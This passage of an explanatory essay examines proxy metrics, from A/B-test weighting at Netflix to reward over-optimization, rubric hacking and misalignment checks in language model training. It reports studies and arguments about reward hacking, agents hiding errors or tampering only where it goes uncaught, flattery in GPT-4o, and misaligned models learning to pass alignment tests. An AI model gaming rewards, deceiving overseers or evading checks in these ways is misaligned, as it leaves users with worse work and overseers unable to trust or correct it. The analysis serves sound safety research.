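The company then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. As n grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and all the weight moves to the north star. A stricter launch threshold (a higher z) increases the noise term and shifts weight toward the more precise metric.

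Chou's simulations use these values, with z = 1.645:

```
Σ = | 1.00  0.08 |        Ω = | 25   8 |        c = | 0.08 |
    | 0.08  0.01 |            |  8  16 |            | 0.01 |
```

The true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.08/√(1.00 × 0.01) = 0.8. With 2,000 users per group, (1 + z²) · 2/n is 0.0037, and the matrix to invert is

```
| 1.0927  0.1096 |
| 0.1096  0.0693 |
```

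The proxy's weight is then proportional to 0.0693 × 0.08 − 0.1096 × 0.01 = 0.0044. The north star's weight is proportional to 1.0927 × 0.01 − 0.1096 × 0.08 = 0.0022. The proxy therefore gets about 67% of the total weight. With 20,000 users, the same calculation gives the proxy 11%.

These percentages depend on the units. The true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star, so even a weight of 11% gives the proxy slightly more influence on the score than the north star. If the company measured each effect in standard deviations of its true effects, the equivalent proxy weights would be 95% and 56%, and the rule would make the same decisions.

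The last three columns of this table come from applying the return formula to Chou's values. They give each rule's return as a share of what the company would gain if it knew every true effect.

| Users per group | Proxy weight | Proxy weight in standard deviations | North star only | Proxy only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% | 95% | 27% | 76% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 56% | 77% | 80% | 87% |

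In Chou's simulations, the blend gave the highest return at every experiment size from 1,000 to 20,000 users, including when a few experiments had unusually large effects. In the small experiment, the blend hardly improves on the proxy, so a company that runs only small tests loses little by ignoring the north star.

A company that looks only at the proxy will also launch some changes that have no effect on the north star, and larger experiments make this mistake more common. By the same formulas, the company launches such a change 34% of the time with 2,000 users and 45% with 20,000. The larger experiment is better at detecting that the proxy moved, but it doesn't make the proxy a better guide to the north star.

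At Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. In 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, about 60% of the groups showed a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. With 5 million users per group, the typical size, the rule gave clicks 52% of the weight and plays 48%. Below about 2 million users it gave clicks all the weight, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90%. The blend had the highest expected return throughout, but this result comes from the fitted model rather than from tracking the returns of launched changes.

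### Why the rule does not carry over to training

This formula may not be suitable for weighting resolved tickets against renewals in an agent's reward, because it treats Σ as fixed. Chou estimates Σ from past experiments, in which engineers proposed changes for many different reasons and clicks and plays happened to move together. An A/B test only accepts or rejects what engineers propose, while training also generates the proposals. Each update moves the agent toward whatever raises the reward, including rare behavior that raises the proxy and nothing else. A correlation of 0.8 among past changes may therefore be weak evidence about the changes that training will find.

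A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how this happens. A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the original model, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, so reward would be an excellent proxy for acceptability in an A/B test. But the answer with the highest reward is C, the worst one. Suppose the trainer maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and gradually relaxes the penalty. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the model shifts from B to A, then falls toward 0.4 as it shifts from A to C.

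Training on a proxy can still work. Zito and colleagues report that Google fed some of its sensitive metrics directly into its machine-learning systems, and that several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience. They also refit their proxy every five or six months in case its relationship to the long-term outcome changes. Trainers of language models can similarly update a learned reward with fresh human feedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the deterioration, but each round of retraining helps less than the last.

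### What happens when training goes too far

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a proxy reward model trained on the preferences of a fixed "gold" model, which stood in for people. As they optimized against the proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call *over-optimization*.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, it is at most roughly

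σ√(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far training moves the model from its original behavior. For example, picking the best of N random answers gives a K slightly below log N. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks making the model worse.

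More data raises this ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the formula's shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

The gold model itself supplied the comparisons in these experiments, so the proxy's mistakes came from its small size and limited data, not from a badly chosen goal. Extra episodes average out the noise in a customer's decision, as noted earlier, because that noise changes from one episode to the next. But once a trainer fits a reward model to noisy data, the resulting error is the same in every episode, and further training teaches the agent to exploit it, just as with distortion.

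Two recent studies found over-optimization with *rubrics*, checklists that an AI judge uses to score answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one from another company, which cost 20 times as much, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the cheap judge's rose.

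Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. Over the last 200 steps on science questions, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the ordinary run had scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), so stopping it there would have helped more.

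In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. A panel of three stronger models checked each criterion that the training judge had newly credited. On medical questions with a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

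Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws, however. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things, and only 9% rewarded avoiding faults. In the terms of the shop example, the stronger judge reduced manipulation but left the distortion. These results rely on AI judges and only one training run per setup, but the judges' preference for the untrained model appeared in all four main runs.

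The damage can also start early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. By the end, the model's accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, although its answers had more citations and legal jargon. A trainer who first checked at step 100 would have missed the start of the decline.

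Over-optimization happens when a proxy's errors are larger for the answers that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The trainer can rarely see uneven errors from the proxy alone and needs a separate measure to reveal them.

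### Rewarding the broad result or only watching it

The shop's owner could mix a little of the renewal rate into the agent's reward, much as some car dealers used a second bonus to correct the first. Or she could keep renewals out of training and use them only to check the results. The informativeness principle supports mixing, because even a very noisy signal should get some weight. But the principle covers only signals used to set rewards, and a measure is also useful as a check. If the agent never trains on renewals, it gets no practice at raising them dishonestly, so a fall in renewals is better evidence that something has gone wrong.

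Renewals are also much more useful for judging a whole training run than for judging a single reply. If training produces twenty improvements of 0.2 percentage points each and their effects add up, detecting the total takes only about 1,600 customers in each group, while detecting a single improvement takes 627,000. Zito and colleagues recommend a check they call a cumulative long-term holdback, in which the company withholds every launch based on the same proxy from one group of users, then compares that group's north star with everyone else's. The shop could do this by keeping some customers on the old agent for a year.

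*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a general case for watching. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an *aligned* model, one that wants what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, and a pass will mean little. If the developer runs the test only at the end, and throws away any model that fails, then half of the models that pass are aligned:

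0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The essay compares this with looking for a French speaker in order to give them a million pounds. Someone who asks strangers to translate a phrase will probably find one, but if they advertise the phrase on a poster, they will get anyone who has looked it up.

The method takes a lot of training, since only 18% of models pass and the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. It also doesn't help much if few models are aligned to begin with. If only 1% are aligned and the test doubles the odds, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

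*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that training on the test is sometimes better. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the original odds times the strength of the test, and training on the test changes both. Suppose the training makes the test useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, perhaps because it shapes the model's values before the model can fake them. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% without training on the test. The reply also objects that repeated attempts aren't independent. Training ideas from the same people in the same field may share the same flaw, so each failure should lower the developer's confidence in the next attempt.

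Developers choose among checkpoints as well as finished models, and this is itself a weak form of optimization. Choosing one checkpoint out of twenty uses at most 4.3 bits of information from the check, compared with hundreds of thousands of rewards in the AppWorld run, so an agent can hardly learn an elaborate trick from it. But the winning checkpoint will look better than it is. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good, and the owner measures each one's renewals on 5,000 customers. By luck alone, the best will appear about one percentage point above its true rate, which is five times the gain from a better reply. She would need to test it on new customers to find out how good it is.

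Developers can sometimes choose a checkpoint without running the slow measure. Mahmoud and colleagues found a quicker signal, the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers once the rubric is removed. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the strong panel's score.

A *veto* uses even less information than a ranking, because it depends only on whether a model meets a minimum. Good results elsewhere can't outweigh it. Cursor uses tests this way before releasing a new version of its coding agent. OpenAI did not treat its testers' unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o as a veto, and users' approval outweighed it. However, if a company adjusts its training after every veto and tries again fifty times, it is optimizing for the check, even though the check is not part of the reward.

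A check also needs to be a different kind of measure from the target. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study noticed the decline in quality only when they judged without the rubric. Similarly, an agent that lies about how hard it is to cancel would pass a check based on renewals. To catch the lie, the owner would have to read conversations or ask customers who renewed whether they knew how to cancel.

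### Training on failures discovered late

Paul Christiano argued against training an agent to avoid the problems that a check finds. He was replying to Barak and Edelman, who doubted in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI would win control by outplanning people. In his example, the coding agent rewarded for an hour of results has learned to hide its errors. Weeks later, the company discovers some of these failures by talking to users or noticing that customers have stopped coming back. It labels them as bad behavior and adds them to the training data.

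This penalizes the agent for tampering that the company catches later. An agent that has stopped tampering will avoid the penalty, but so will one that tampers only in ways the company never catches. The second agent considers what happens weeks after release, although the company only wanted an hour's work. Christiano warned that if the company repeats the process over longer and longer periods, the remaining failures will be ones it can't discover or can't undo.

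He thought selection alone could have the same effect. Suppose 95% of AI systems cheat on the hour's results whenever they can, and 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now because being caught would hurt those goals. A company that discards every system it catches will keep the 5%. The defense of end-of-training tests has the same gap, since half of the models that passed in that example were misaligned.

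Christiano accepted his critics' point that hidden faults would usually do the company some harm. But when a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a company can often remove the visible cases quickly with more training, which is the response he feared. Another participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each use makes sense on its own but resistant cases accumulate.

One of the essay's authors proposed that a company train an agent before release and not train it afterwards on how its work turned out, so the agent would have no stake in those results. He also expected companies to give the writing and testing of code to different AIs, each with a simple target such as a faster website. Christiano welcomed the division of work but doubted that people could settle disputes between AIs that understood the software far better than they did. Christiano also expected companies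 to resume training if an agent behaved worse in use than in training.

An agent trained on known failures might learn to be honest, or it might learn a list of things to avoid. Christiano thought researchers could probably measure which. A company that has discovered sixty kinds of failure could train on thirty and check whether the other thirty also disappear. If they do, the agent has probably learned something general, and if they persist, it has learned the list. But the company was able to find all sixty, so even a good result is weaker evidence about failures it can't find.
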